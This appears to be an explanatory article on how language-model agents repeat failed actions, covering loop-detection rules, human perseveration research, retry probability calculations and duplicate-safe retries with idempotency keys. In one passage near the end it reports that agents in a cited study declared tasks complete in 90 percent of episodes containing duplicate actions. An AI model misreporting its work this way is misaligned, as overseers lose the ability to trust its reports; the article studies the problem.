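# Repeated actions and adaptive retrying in language-model agents

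## Agents, failed actions and the idea of perseveration

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. Its actions often fail. For example, a command may stop with an error, an edit may not apply, or a click may leave the page unchanged. Sometimes the agent then repeats the same action, perhaps many times, and sometimes it bases its next attempt on a new idea of what went wrong. Neurologists and psychologists have long used the word "perseveration" for continuing a response after feedback has shown that it no longer works, and some researchers now apply the term to language models.

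Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a small Python project. The agent runs the project's tests, and they stop with the message "No module named yaml" because Python cannot find a library the program needs. The agent could run the same test command again. It could run the tests with other flags, for example to get more detailed output. It could install the missing package and then run the original test command again. Or it could try the install, see the download time out, wait a minute and run the same install command again. The text of the commands alone is not enough to tell which of these moves are blind.

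### How an agent acts

The agent in any such case runs in a simple cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a few facts such as the current folder, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to run a shell command. The harness runs any requested call and appends the request and the result to the prompt. The result, called the observation, may be command output, an error message or a web page. The model then receives the whole, longer prompt and writes its next action. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, and a single user request can take hundreds of calls.

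The harness only adds text to the end of the prompt, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. After the failed test run, the model's input therefore contains the test command and the error. If the agent runs the command again, its input contains two copies of each. But every model has a limit on how much text it can take in, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the record with a shorter one, which is called context compression. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through the command line, lists loss of detail as a risk of this type of method.

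A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, a booking agent may finish by reporting that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A count of repeated commands may likewise change if either the model or the harness changes.

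Three benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading, supply many of the trajectories that researchers study. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from resolved bug reports and requests in open-source Python projects, and the agent must write a code change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reporting scores on it because reviewers found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 difficult problems they audited, and because leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. An agent that remembers the fix will run into fewer failures, so trajectories from this benchmark may show less about how agents behave when they are stuck.

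Terminal-Bench has 89 hand-made tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each comes with a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). For web tasks, Zhou, Xu and colleagues built a working shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management site, and wrote 812 tasks for them (*WebArena*, 2023). A later release, WebArena-Verified, keeps the same setting but has audited tasks and reference answers. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), among other works, uses it.

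All three benchmarks grade only the result. An agent that runs a broken command thirty times and then solves the task scores the same as one that solves it straight away, so anyone interested in repetition has to read the trajectories.

Developers influence what an agent does after a failure partly through two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded trajectories, usually successful ones. Bin and colleagues note that a model learns common commands and workflows from these records but little about diagnosing a failure or backing out of a wrong assumption, because filtering for success can remove the parts where the agent got into trouble. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model makes its own multi-step attempts at tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to a reward, such as one for passing the tests. The model does encounter its own failures this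 way, but a single reward at the end does not distinguish useful steps from wasted ones, and Bin and colleagues warn that such sparse rewards may reinforce brittle behaviour. Some methods therefore also score individual steps.

### Perseveration in people

*An investigation into the Significance of Perseveration* traces the term "perseveration" to Neisser, who introduced it into psychiatry in 1894 (some other accounts give 1895). He used it in the clinical sense that is relevant here, an abnormally persistent repetition of an activity that should already have ended, as when a patient keeps saying or writing a word where it does not belong. In 1900 Müller brought the term into psychology with a much wider meaning, the tendency of any idea to come back to mind unprompted.

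Perseveration covers quite different behaviours. *Multi-plasticities*, a chapter on how perseveration and habit differ, describes three types that Sandson and Albert distinguished in 1984. In "stuck-in-set" perseveration, a person keeps following a rule that used to be right. In "recurrent" perseveration, an earlier response, such as a word, comes back later. In "continuous" perseveration, a person repeats one action without a break, as when a patient drawing a flower keeps adding petals.

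The standard test for the stuck-in-set form is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. *Error in Sequential Action* (Cooper, 2024) describes the procedure. The participant sees four target cards, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and has to match each new card to one of them by colour, number or shape. The experimenter doesn't state the rule and says only whether each match is "correct" or "incorrect". After a run of correct answers, typically six or ten, the experimenter changes the rule without warning. A participant who keeps sorting by the old rule despite negative feedback makes a perseverative error. A participant who abandons a rule while it is still correct makes a set-loss error.

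Healthy people perseverate too. Cooper gave the 128-card version to people recruited online, and the 47 included in the results averaged 20.4 perseverative errors and 2.1 set-loss errors. The usual scoring method, Heaton's, adds to the perseverative count by including the first wrong answer after a rule change, when the participant has not yet had any sign of the change. That answer is sensible given the evidence. A count of an agent's repeated actions can go wrong in the same way if it includes repeats that no feedback had yet ruled out.

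The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test counts an error as perseverative when a person keeps using a rejected rule, whether or not they repeat the same movement. Suppose a participant sorts a green card by colour, onto the green stars, and is told that this was wrong. If the next card is blue and the participant puts it on the blue circles, they have pressed a different button but still made a perseverative error. Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke (2023), in *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks*, used only cards on which each choice reveals the rule behind it, so they could separate errors that repeated the previous choice from errors that did not. Their student participants were less likely to keep a rejected rule when it meant choosing the same target card again. In one condition they did so on 5.7 percent of the trials where such an error was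 possible, compared with 8.7 percent when the old rule led to a different card. For agents, this is a reason to examine the belief behind a command and not just its wording.

Perseveration also differs from habit, although both involve repeating an action more or less automatically. *Multi-plasticities* links the distinction to two laws that the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in 1911. Under the law of effect, people and animals repeat responses that had satisfying consequences, which is how habits usually form. Under the law of exercise, repetition strengthens a response regardless of its consequences, and the chapter connects this with perseveration. A habit needs its cue, can persist for years without it, and may serve the person's current goal or work against it. Perseveration typically lasts seconds or minutes, needs no stable cue, and by definition works against the current goal.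 By that standard, an agent that lists the files in a folder at the start of every task has something closer to a habit. It would be perseverating if it kept listing them after finding that the file it needed was not there.

### Language models in card-sorting and reversal tasks

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave a text version of the card-sorting test to six open models, all now old, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. The models sorted between 27 and 44 percent of the cards correctly, while people usually sort 70 to 80 percent correctly. Between 31 and 50 percent of the models' answers followed the previous rule. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents, which usually reason before they act.

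In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested three newer models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.2, on a simpler problem. The model chooses between two planets, E and V, and each choice wins or loses 100 gold coins. In one hidden state E wins 80 percent of the time and V 20 percent, in a second the odds are reversed, and in a third both planets win half the time. The state changes once the model has picked the better planet in at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or otherwise after 16 trials. The states follow a set cycle under the fixed schedule, while under the random schedule the next state is drawn at random. The model is told that the better planet may change several times and that even the better planet sometimes loses. On every trial it sees all its earlier choices and their results and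 must answer with a single letter. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials under each schedule.

After a win, all three models chose the same planet again more than 93 percent of the time. After a loss, they switched much less often than people did. The table shows results for the fixed schedule before the slash and the random schedule after it. The human figures come from a single comparison task.

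| Player | Switched after a loss | Average trials on the old choice after a reversal | Average wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% / 3.8% | 19.6 / 27.4 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini-3 | 23.5% / 21.0% | 7.2 / 10.1 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% / 20.9% | 7.3 / 10.9 | 120 / 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

Staying with the same planet after a loss can be reasonable. The better planet loses one time in five, and a player who left it after every loss would do badly. Gemini-3 switched less than half as often as people and, under the random schedule, won almost as much. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, won only 84 of 250 trials under the fixed schedule. Random guessing would win about 125, because the two planets' chances of winning always add up to one.

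The longer runs on the old choice under the random schedule are less reliable evidence than the fixed-schedule figures. Wang and colleagues interpret these runs as a sign that unpredictability made the models more rigid. But no state lasts more than 16 trials, so an average of 27 must include runs that continued past the next change, when the old choice was no longer the wrong one. The random schedule can also return to the same good planet after a period of even odds, and a model that correctly stays with it still adds to the count under the paper's definition. The models also won more under this schedule.

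To look for an explanation of the behaviour, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning model to the choices. It gives each planet a value Q, which starts at zero and moves towards the latest result r (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) by the rule Q ← Q + η(r − Q). The learning rate η can differ between wins and losses. The probability of choosing E is then 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q_E − Q_V))), so a larger β makes small differences in value affect the choice more strongly. Under the fixed schedule, DeepSeek-V3.2's fitted learning rate was 0.42 after wins and 0.03 after losses. Gemini-3's two rates were about equal, at 0.25 and 0.26, but its β was 7.4, compared with 1.3 for people. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore seems to stay with a planet because losses barely change its value, and Gemini-3 because it strongly favours whichever planet has a slightly higher value. Wang and colleagues caution that these numbers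 describe the fitted model and are not psychological constants. When they let each result also change the value of the planet not chosen, Gemini-3's β fell to 4.7.

None of this measures how often agents perseverate while working on tasks. A loss of a hundred coins may be bad luck, while the error "No module named yaml" identifies the fault, and an agent can usually reason about the message and inspect the system before it acts again. The same method of measurement still applies to agents, which is to find the point at which feedback counted against a response and measure how long the response continued after it.

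The word "perseveration" describes behaviour and doesn't imply a shared cause with brain injury. Even among patients, perseveration has no single cause. The Wisconsin test owes much of its standing to Milner's 1963 work, in which people with damage to the prefrontal cortex had trouble abandoning a sorting rule. Yet *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* links the recurrent form to aphasia, the stuck-in-set form to Parkinson's disease and the continuous form to damage in the right hemisphere. It also lists several rival explanations, including a failure to inhibit the last response and a deficit of attention. De Langis and colleagues add that the architecture of a language model is not analogous to human cognition. An agent that reruns a failed command fifty times perseverates in the descriptive sense, but explaining why requires evidence about models and harnesses.

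## What counts as a repeated action

Researchers who count repeated actions need a rule for when two actions are the same, and their rules differ widely. Some compare only the text of the actions, some also compare the results, and some compare only the first word or two of a command. The same trajectory can therefore contain many loops under one rule and none under another.

### Comparing the actions alone

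The strictest way to compare two actions is character by character. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts consecutive calls to the same tool with byte-identical arguments and adds a reminder to the model's input when the count reaches five. Reading a long file in sections doesn't trigger the reminder, because each call starts from a new position in the file. But rerunning a broken command with one extra flag also resets the count, so the rule misses repeated attempts that differ only in wording.

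*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) counts a coding agent as stuck in a loop if it repeats the same action three times in a row. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on joint tests of several models as agents, uses nearly the same rule. It counts calls to the same tool with exactly the same arguments for at least three consecutive turns, which one model made in 12.4 percent of its runs. The report interprets such repetition as an inability to process feedback, but neither rule depends on what the feedback was. In the report's example, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. If that was a move in a game and each move led somewhere new, the agent was making progress on its task.

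Many detectors first put actions into a standard form, so that trivial differences do not hide a repeat. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ignores spacing and the order of arguments when it collects pairs of actions for training, each made up of a repeat and the action that later ended the repetition. This made little difference, yielding 9,403 pairs compared with 9,294 when matching the exact text.

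Agents that work through a screen need a looser standard for what counts as a repeat, because two clicks on the same button may land a few pixels apart. *CANDID* (2026), a method for such agents, describes each action by its type, target position and simplified text, and treats nearby positions as the same target. Because this rule can flag harmless scrolling, whenever it flags a repeat the method shows the model the current screenshot and recent trajectory and asks whether the agent really is in a loop.

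### Comparing actions and results

Chen and colleagues count a repeat only if the result is also the same. Let a_t be the tool call at step t and o_t the observation it returned, and let κ be the function that puts a call into standard form. Each step then has a signature x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t), and

s_t = 1 if x_t = x_i for some earlier step i < t, and s_t = 0 otherwise.

A step with s_t = 1 is a "looping action", and a trajectory loops if it contains at least one. The two steps' observations must match byte for byte, but the steps can be far apart.

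One example comes from CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that an agent has to solve through tool calls. The agent was counting clusters of online servers on a grid. It ran the same search for an unvisited server three times and got the position 3,0 each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The second and third searches are looping actions.

The rule leaves out a repeated call that returns something new, because the agent may be checking the effect of its own work. For example, an agent that installs a missing library and then reruns the tests learns whether the installation helped. A rule that compared only the calls would count these repeats too. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked on CodeGym with context compression, 24.9 percent of its steps were looping actions and another 10.6 percent were repeated calls with a new observation.

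An unchanged observation can still be informative. If an agent edits a function, reruns a failing test and gets exactly the same output, the rerun counts as a looping action, although the agent has just learned that its edit did not work. The opposite error occurs when the output changes for an irrelevant reason. The Python test runner pytest reports how long the tests took, so the outputs of two runs of the same failing test may differ by a hundredth of a second, and the second run is not counted. When Chen and colleagues accepted observations that were at least 90 percent similar, the number of training pairs rose from 9,403 to 10,265.

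The definition also compares each call with the whole trajectory, including parts that are no longer in the model's input. With compression, 57.3 percent of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a looping action, but only 25.2 percent repeated a call that was still present word for word in the input. In the other looping runs, the harness had replaced every repeated call with a summary. The smaller figure is the safer measure of perseveration, since an agent can hardly ignore feedback that it no longer has.

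OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, uses a stricter definition. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, the software flags an agent when the same action produces the same observation at least four times, or when the same action leads to an error at least three times. It compares actions by tool, content and "thought", the reasoning the agent wrote alongside the action. The detector would therefore miss an agent that keeps running the same command but words its reasoning differently each time. A strict definition makes sense for a detector that can halt a live run, because a false alarm may stop the agent before it finishes the task.

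Older source code from OpenHands treats two command outputs as the same if the command and its exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure) match, even if their text differs. This prevents the changing times in pytest's output from making repeated results look different. But it would also flag an agent that checks on a long build four times in a row and sees it advance from 20 to 80 percent, because each check succeeds with the same exit code.

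### Base commands, states and cycles

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, use a much looser rule. They reduce each command to a "base command" by removing any environment settings at the front, keeping only the last of several chained commands, and dropping the arguments. Some commands keep a second word, as in "git checkout". They then find the longest run of identical base commands. An agent that views ten different files one after another has a run of ten, and file views made up 73 percent of the longest runs in the model they studied. Long runs can come from an agent paging through a file when it should have searched, the behaviour that worried Yang and colleagues, or from one that keeps trying new flags on a command that cannot work. Careful reading also produces long runs, and the rule does not distinguish it from either of these.

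*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, defines an "interrupt loop" as at least five consecutive turns that each include a command to interrupt, exit or kill a program. It also measures how often a turn inside such a loop exactly repeats the previous turn's commands. The share of runs with interrupt loops fell only slightly, from 12.9 percent for a model from partway through training to 11.6 percent for a later version that had been through reinforcement learning, but the share of exact repeats inside the loops fell from 61.8 percent to 0.3 percent.

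Another approach counts an action as repeated only if the agent takes it again in the same state. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) describes each state by facts such as the agent's location, what it carries, the condition of objects and the actions available. The description leaves out the step number and the history, which change even when the agent makes no progress. If the agent proposes an action that it has already carried out twice in the same state, a language model takes over from the faster decision model for up to two actions. This catches an agent that returns to an earlier state by a different route, without penalising one that repeats an action in a new state. However, the method needs an environment with a short list of relevant facts. The state of an ordinary computer includes every file and running program, and nobody can say in advance which of them matter.

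Agents can also repeat a cycle of several actions, for example by opening a file, running a test, and then doing both again. A rule that requires three identical actions in a row misses these cycles. The older OpenHands code checks for two action-observation pairs that alternate over the last six steps. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) handles longer cycles by turning each trajectory into a graph of its distinct actions and measuring how many actions pass, on average, before the agent repeats an earlier one. But returning to an action is not in itself a fault, and the paper notes that an agent may need to repeat a series of actions to solve a hard problem bit by bit.

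*SEAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "loop" most loosely. It also counts a sequence of actions irrelevant to the task as a loop, even if none of them repeats an earlier one.

Chen and colleagues counted five patterns in the same set of runs, which isolates the effect of the rule. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on CodeGym with its full history. The last column is the odds of failure in runs with the pattern divided by the odds in runs without it, so a number above one means runs with the pattern failed more often.

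| Pattern | Share of runs with at least one | Share of actions | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, same observation | 28.6% | 6.6% | 1.62 |
| Same call, new observation | 30.0% | 8.9% | 2.00 |
| Same tool, other arguments, with the same observation or only a small change to the arguments | 75.7% | 46.7% | 0.68 |
| Different action, observation already seen | 52.3% | 21.1% | 0.69 |
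| Switching from one set of arguments to another and back within three calls | 3.3% | 0.4% | 3.10 |

Near-duplicates were seven times as common as exact loops, and more common in successful runs. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to exclude them and define a loop strictly. But by the same measure, repeats that returned a new observation, which they call productive, were more strongly associated with failure than loops were. Harder tasks may produce longer runs with more repeats of both kinds. The failure rates do not support excluding productive repeats, so the case for excluding them has to rest on what the agent can learn from them.

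### One trajectory under three rules

The following ten steps are an invented version of the earlier yaml repair, in which each command prints only the result shown.

| Step | Command | Result | Looping action (Chen) | Identical actions in a row (Pan) | Identical base commands in a row (Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pytest | No module named yaml | no | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | pytest -v | The same error in a longer report | no | 1 | 2 |
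| 3 | pip install pyyaml | Download timed out | no | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | pip install pyyaml | Download timed out | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | pip install pyyaml | Installed | no | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | pytest | 1 failed, 11 passed | no | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | cat loader.py | File contents | no | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | cat config.py | File contents | no | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | cat settings.yaml | File contents | no | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | cat test_loader.py | File contents | no | 1 | 4 |

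Chen and colleagues' rule identifies one looping action, at step 4. Pan and colleagues' rule marks the whole trajectory as stuck because of steps 3 to 5. The longest run under Yang and colleagues' rule is four actions, at steps 7 to 10. OpenHands' tests for repeated results and repeated errors are not triggered, because no action returned the same observation four times or led to an error three times.

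Step 2 is the hardest decision to defend, because the first error message already showed which library was missing and a longer report of the error was no use. None of the three rules picks out this step. Reading four files was ordinary work, and repeating the installation was sensible because a download that times out may work on the next try, as it did here.

### Share of steps and share of trajectories

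Studies also differ in whether they report the share of steps that are repeats or the share of trajectories that contain at least one. If 100 trajectories of 50 steps each contain one repeat apiece, 2 percent of steps are repeats, but 100 percent of trajectories contain one. If instead two of the trajectories contain 49 repeats each and the others contain none, about 2 percent of steps are still repeats, but only 2 percent of trajectories contain one.

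In the compressed CodeGym runs, 24.9 percent of steps were repeats, and 57.3 percent of runs contained at least one repeat. If each step had the same independent chance p of being a repeat, a run of n steps would contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.249 and the average of 15 steps per run, that is almost 99 percent. The actual share is far lower because the repeats were concentrated in certain runs. Runs with any repeats had 6.5 of them on average.

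A study that lets its agents take more steps will also tend to report a larger share of looping trajectories for the same model. Chen and colleagues found that looping actions made up 4.1 percent of the first five steps of a run and 42.8 percent of steps 16 to 20, though only some runs last that long, and they may be the harder ones.

### Loops written into the program

All these rules are meant for repeats that the model chooses. Sometimes the repetition comes instead from the program around the model, because its developer wrote a loop without a reliable stopping condition. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such faults in 6,549 public agent projects. Their tool analyzes the code without running it, searching for paths that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other costly steps with no effective limit. It reported 74 cases, and manual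 review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

One confirmed case is LiteRAG, a planning program that prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. The code, rather than the model, triggers each retry. In another case, an NVIDIA virtual assistant, the program responds to an empty answer by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again, also without a limit. This loop depends on both the program's design and the model's behaviour, because a usable answer would end it.

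A practical way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the program would have carried out a different action if the model had proposed one. An agent that reruns a failing test could have done something else on any turn, whereas LiteRAG's code allows only another request for a plan.

The 47 projects are 0.7 percent of those scanned. The 68 cases are places where the code permits endless repetition, but Hou and colleagues did not measure how often agents actually get stuck. They also excluded agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, which covers most of the behaviour that the other studies count. Agent frameworks offer limits on turns or retries, but developers sometimes leave them out or limit only an inner loop, so the outer loop can still run forever.

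### Which published rates can be compared

Repetition rates are safest to compare between two agents in the same study, with the same counting rule, tasks, harness and step limit. The 57.3 percent of looping trajectories on CodeGym includes any run with at least one repeat, while the 12.4 percent in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* requires three identical calls in a row. The tasks were different too, so these figures do not show that the first model repeats itself more.

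Figures from a single paper can mislead in the same way. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B looped in 55.2 percent of runs on ALFWorld and 96.5 percent on ScienceWorld, two other sets of agent tasks, but each environment used its own repeat detector. They also tested a program that refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. With this program, 5.7 percent of runs looped when counting only the calls that ran, and 46.7 percent when counting refused calls as well. The agent proposed a call it had already run in 71.3 percent of runs.

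Researchers can partly compare some rules by applying them to the same trajectories. One pattern OpenHands looks for is four identical actions and observations in a row. Any run with this pattern also contains a loop under Chen and colleagues' rule and three identical actions under Pan and colleagues' rule, so the pattern's rate cannot be higher than either of theirs. The full OpenHands detector can have a higher rate because it also flags other patterns, such as two alternating actions, which never produce three identical actions in a row. Either Chen and colleagues' rate or Pan and colleagues' rate can be the higher of the two. Three identical calls with three different results count only under Pan and colleagues' rule, while a repeat twenty steps later with the same result counts only under Chen and colleagues' rule.

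## When repeating the same action is reasonable

The install command in the yaml repair worked on the third try because the earlier download timeouts were a transient fault, a failure that can clear without any change by the agent. Repeating an action also makes sense while an agent waits, since it may have to check a long build several times before the build finishes. It is also reasonable when an action has random results. If a test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code, one failure is weak evidence about the next run.

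In each case the agent still has to decide when to stop, and a short calculation shows what that decision depends on.

### How many retries are worth making

Suppose an action has failed once, and the agent believes with probability p that the fault is transient. If it is, each retry succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. If it isn't, no retry will ever succeed. A transient fault then produces k failed retries in a row with probability (1 − q)^k, while a lasting fault produces them with certainty. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's belief that the fault is transient after k failed retries should be

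p(1 − q)^k / (p(1 − q)^k + 1 − p).

The chance that the next retry succeeds is this belief multiplied by q. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, it falls quickly:

| Failed retries so far | Belief that the fault is transient | Chance that the next retry succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Now suppose the agent could also download the package from another server, which takes as much effort as a retry and works 30 percent of the time whatever caused the first failure. The agent should retry once, because the first retry has a 48 percent chance of success, and then switch servers, because a second retry has only an 18 percent chance. If the agent tries one option and then, if necessary, the other, it makes 1 + 0.52 = 1.52 attempts on average when it retries first and 1 + 0.70 = 1.70 when it starts with the other server. After one failed retry, these averages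 become 1.82 and 1.70, so the other server should come next. If that fails too, a second retry may be worth making, since its chance of success is still 18 percent.

When a retry and its alternative need different amounts of time or other resources, the agent should compare their chances of success per unit of resource used. If the retry is a ten-minute test run and the alternative takes one minute, the agent should try the alternative first as long as it is more than a tenth as likely to work.

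The weakest assumption here is that retries are independent. If a server is down for five minutes, every retry in the first minute will fail. Immediate retries therefore often have a low q, and their failure is weak evidence against a transient fault. With q = 0.2 and the same p, two failed retries lower the belief in a transient fault only from 0.60 to 0.49. Waiting before the next attempt raises q, so success becomes more likely and another failure more informative. This is why programmers often lengthen the wait after each failed attempt.

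If an agent is certain that a test's results are random, its belief p is 1 and stays at 1 however many retries fail. For example, a test that passes 70 percent of the time still has a 70 percent chance of passing after five failures. But agents are seldom certain that a test is random, and a long run of failures should make them doubt it. Rerunning a test until it passes shows only that the test can pass, and doesn't prove that the code is right.

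An agent waiting for a build can reasonably repeat the same status check, because "still running" is the normal result until the build finishes. That result is evidence of a fault only once the build has taken much longer than usual. Until then, the agent mainly has to choose a sensible interval between checks. A build that normally takes ten minutes does not need a check every second.

### Giving up after a random failure

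*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a setting where retrying is almost always right. The agent receives 28 tools with meaningless names, such as fn_efc8, and has to discover what they do while solving five tasks in a row. In one condition, each correctly formed call has a 15 percent chance of returning a timeout message instead of its result, so a retry has an 85 percent chance of working. The tools only read information, so repeating a call does no harm, and timeouts do not count towards the agent's limit on actions.

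Many models still moved on without retrying. The table shows how often some of them retried a timed-out call, and how often they completed all five tasks without and with the random failures.

| Model | Retried immediately | Retried eventually | Completed all tasks, without / with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.8% | 78.7% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 58.6% | 10% / 5% |
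| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9% | 59.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.3% | 43.3% | 55% / 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 18.7% | 100% / 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0% / 0% |

Toh and colleagues interpret the low retry rates as a failure to distinguish random noise from a real error, which leads the agent to drop a correct idea about a tool and search again. This may be what happened to Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both did worse once calls could fail. But each condition had only 20 episodes, so Gemini's drop amounts to three episodes. GPT-OSS 20B completed no tasks even without random failures, so its low retry rate cannot explain its score. An agent exploring unknown tools may also learn just as much by trying a different one, so some of the missing retries may not have been mistakes. The results are better evidence that many models abandon an action after one timeout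 than of how much this lowers their scores.

### Requests that may already have worked

An agent can safely repeat a request to read a file, but repeating a payment request is risky. When a payment request times out, the agent cannot determine whether the request never ran, is still running, or finished without the reply getting through. In the last two cases, a retry may charge the customer twice.

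The risk of a duplicate changes the earlier calculation. Let a be the probability that the original request will never take effect, V the value of getting the action done, and D the harm from doing it twice. Compared with not retrying, a retry gains V with probability a and loses D with probability 1 − a. Ignoring the small overhead of the call itself, a retry is worthwhile only if aV > (1 − a)D. If the three explanations for the timeout are equally likely, a is one third, so V must be more than twice D.

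Programmers can remove most of this risk with an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request. The server stores the label and, if another request arrives with the same one, returns the original result without acting again. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. The client must reuse that key when it retries, because a key recomputed in a later time window would be different and the server would treat the retry as a new request.

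An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the first request included it, the retry has the same content, and the server still has the key stored when the retry arrives. Some actions need no key because doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a customer's status to "active" is one example, and installing a package that is already installed is usually another.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests whether models use keys correctly. In the main experiment, a request with a key, such as one to create a software release, has timed out, and a lookup finds no release. According to the prompt, the lookup may be out of date, the original request may still go through, and the server will not act twice on requests with the same key. The model then makes a single decision to retry with or without a key, wait, stop, or end without claiming success. Only a retry with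 the original key completes the task whatever happened to the first request.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, made that choice every time. A third, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in all 40 trials when the prompt showed only the original key. When the prompt also showed a second, invalid key, Luna's choice depended on how the second key was labelled. With the label "Alternative key string", Luna used the original key in 39 of 40 trials. With "Candidate recovery key", it used the original key in 10 trials, retried with the invalid one in 11, which risked a duplicate, and did not retry in 19, which left the task unresolved although a safe retry was available. Liu and colleagues used only four tasks and switched off the models' reasoning, so these counts are not estimates of how often agents make such errors in real use.

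In a second experiment, the prompt included no key and stated only that a lookup had found nothing. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry in 648 of 768 decisions. Liu and colleagues propose that an agent should retry without a key only if it has proof that the original request has ended and can have no later effect. The agents had no such proof, but Liu and colleagues do not call their choices wrong, because the prompts never explained that the lookup could be out of date. Listing "retry" first among the options lowered the retry rate by 17 to 27 percentage points, so the choice did not depend only on the risk of a duplicate.

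### Checking before a retry

Without a key, an agent can check whether the action has taken effect before trying again, but Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this cannot always prevent duplicates. A request that times out may be lost or just slow. Until a slow request takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart. To guarantee that it finishes the task if the request was lost, the agent must resend it at some point. If the original is slow enough, it will take effect after the second request, and the action will happen twice. Waiting before checking solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

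Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment. The instructions normally asked the agent to do everything exactly once. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5 percent of episodes, because they checked first, while weaker models did so in 18 percent. But when the original request was still on its way, even the strongest models created a duplicate in 56 percent of episodes.

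Better tools helped more than better judgement in these cases. When Li changed the services so that every request to create or alter something accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. But automatic retries that the model couldn't see reduced the share of episodes in which every action was done exactly once from 72 to 50 percent. Agents were also poor at noticing duplicates, and reported the task as complete in 90 percent of the episodes that contained one.

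Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues used two office tasks to measure the benefit of checking an action's result before retrying it. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. They ran Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times in a simulator that produced timeouts, out-of-date readings and half-finished updates at three rates. In half the runs, the prompt told the agent to retry failed calls directly. In the other half, a program around the tools checked the result first. It retried only if the action seemed not to have happened, and then at most once and with a key.

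At the highest fault rate, this program cut the share of customer runs with a duplicate from 72 to 20 percent and raised the success rate from 64 to 100 percent. The prompt told the agents to retry blindly, so the 72 percent does not measure their default behavior.

A separate comparison on the customer task added a version that checked but never retried. It did at least as well as the version that did both:

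| Method | Success | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

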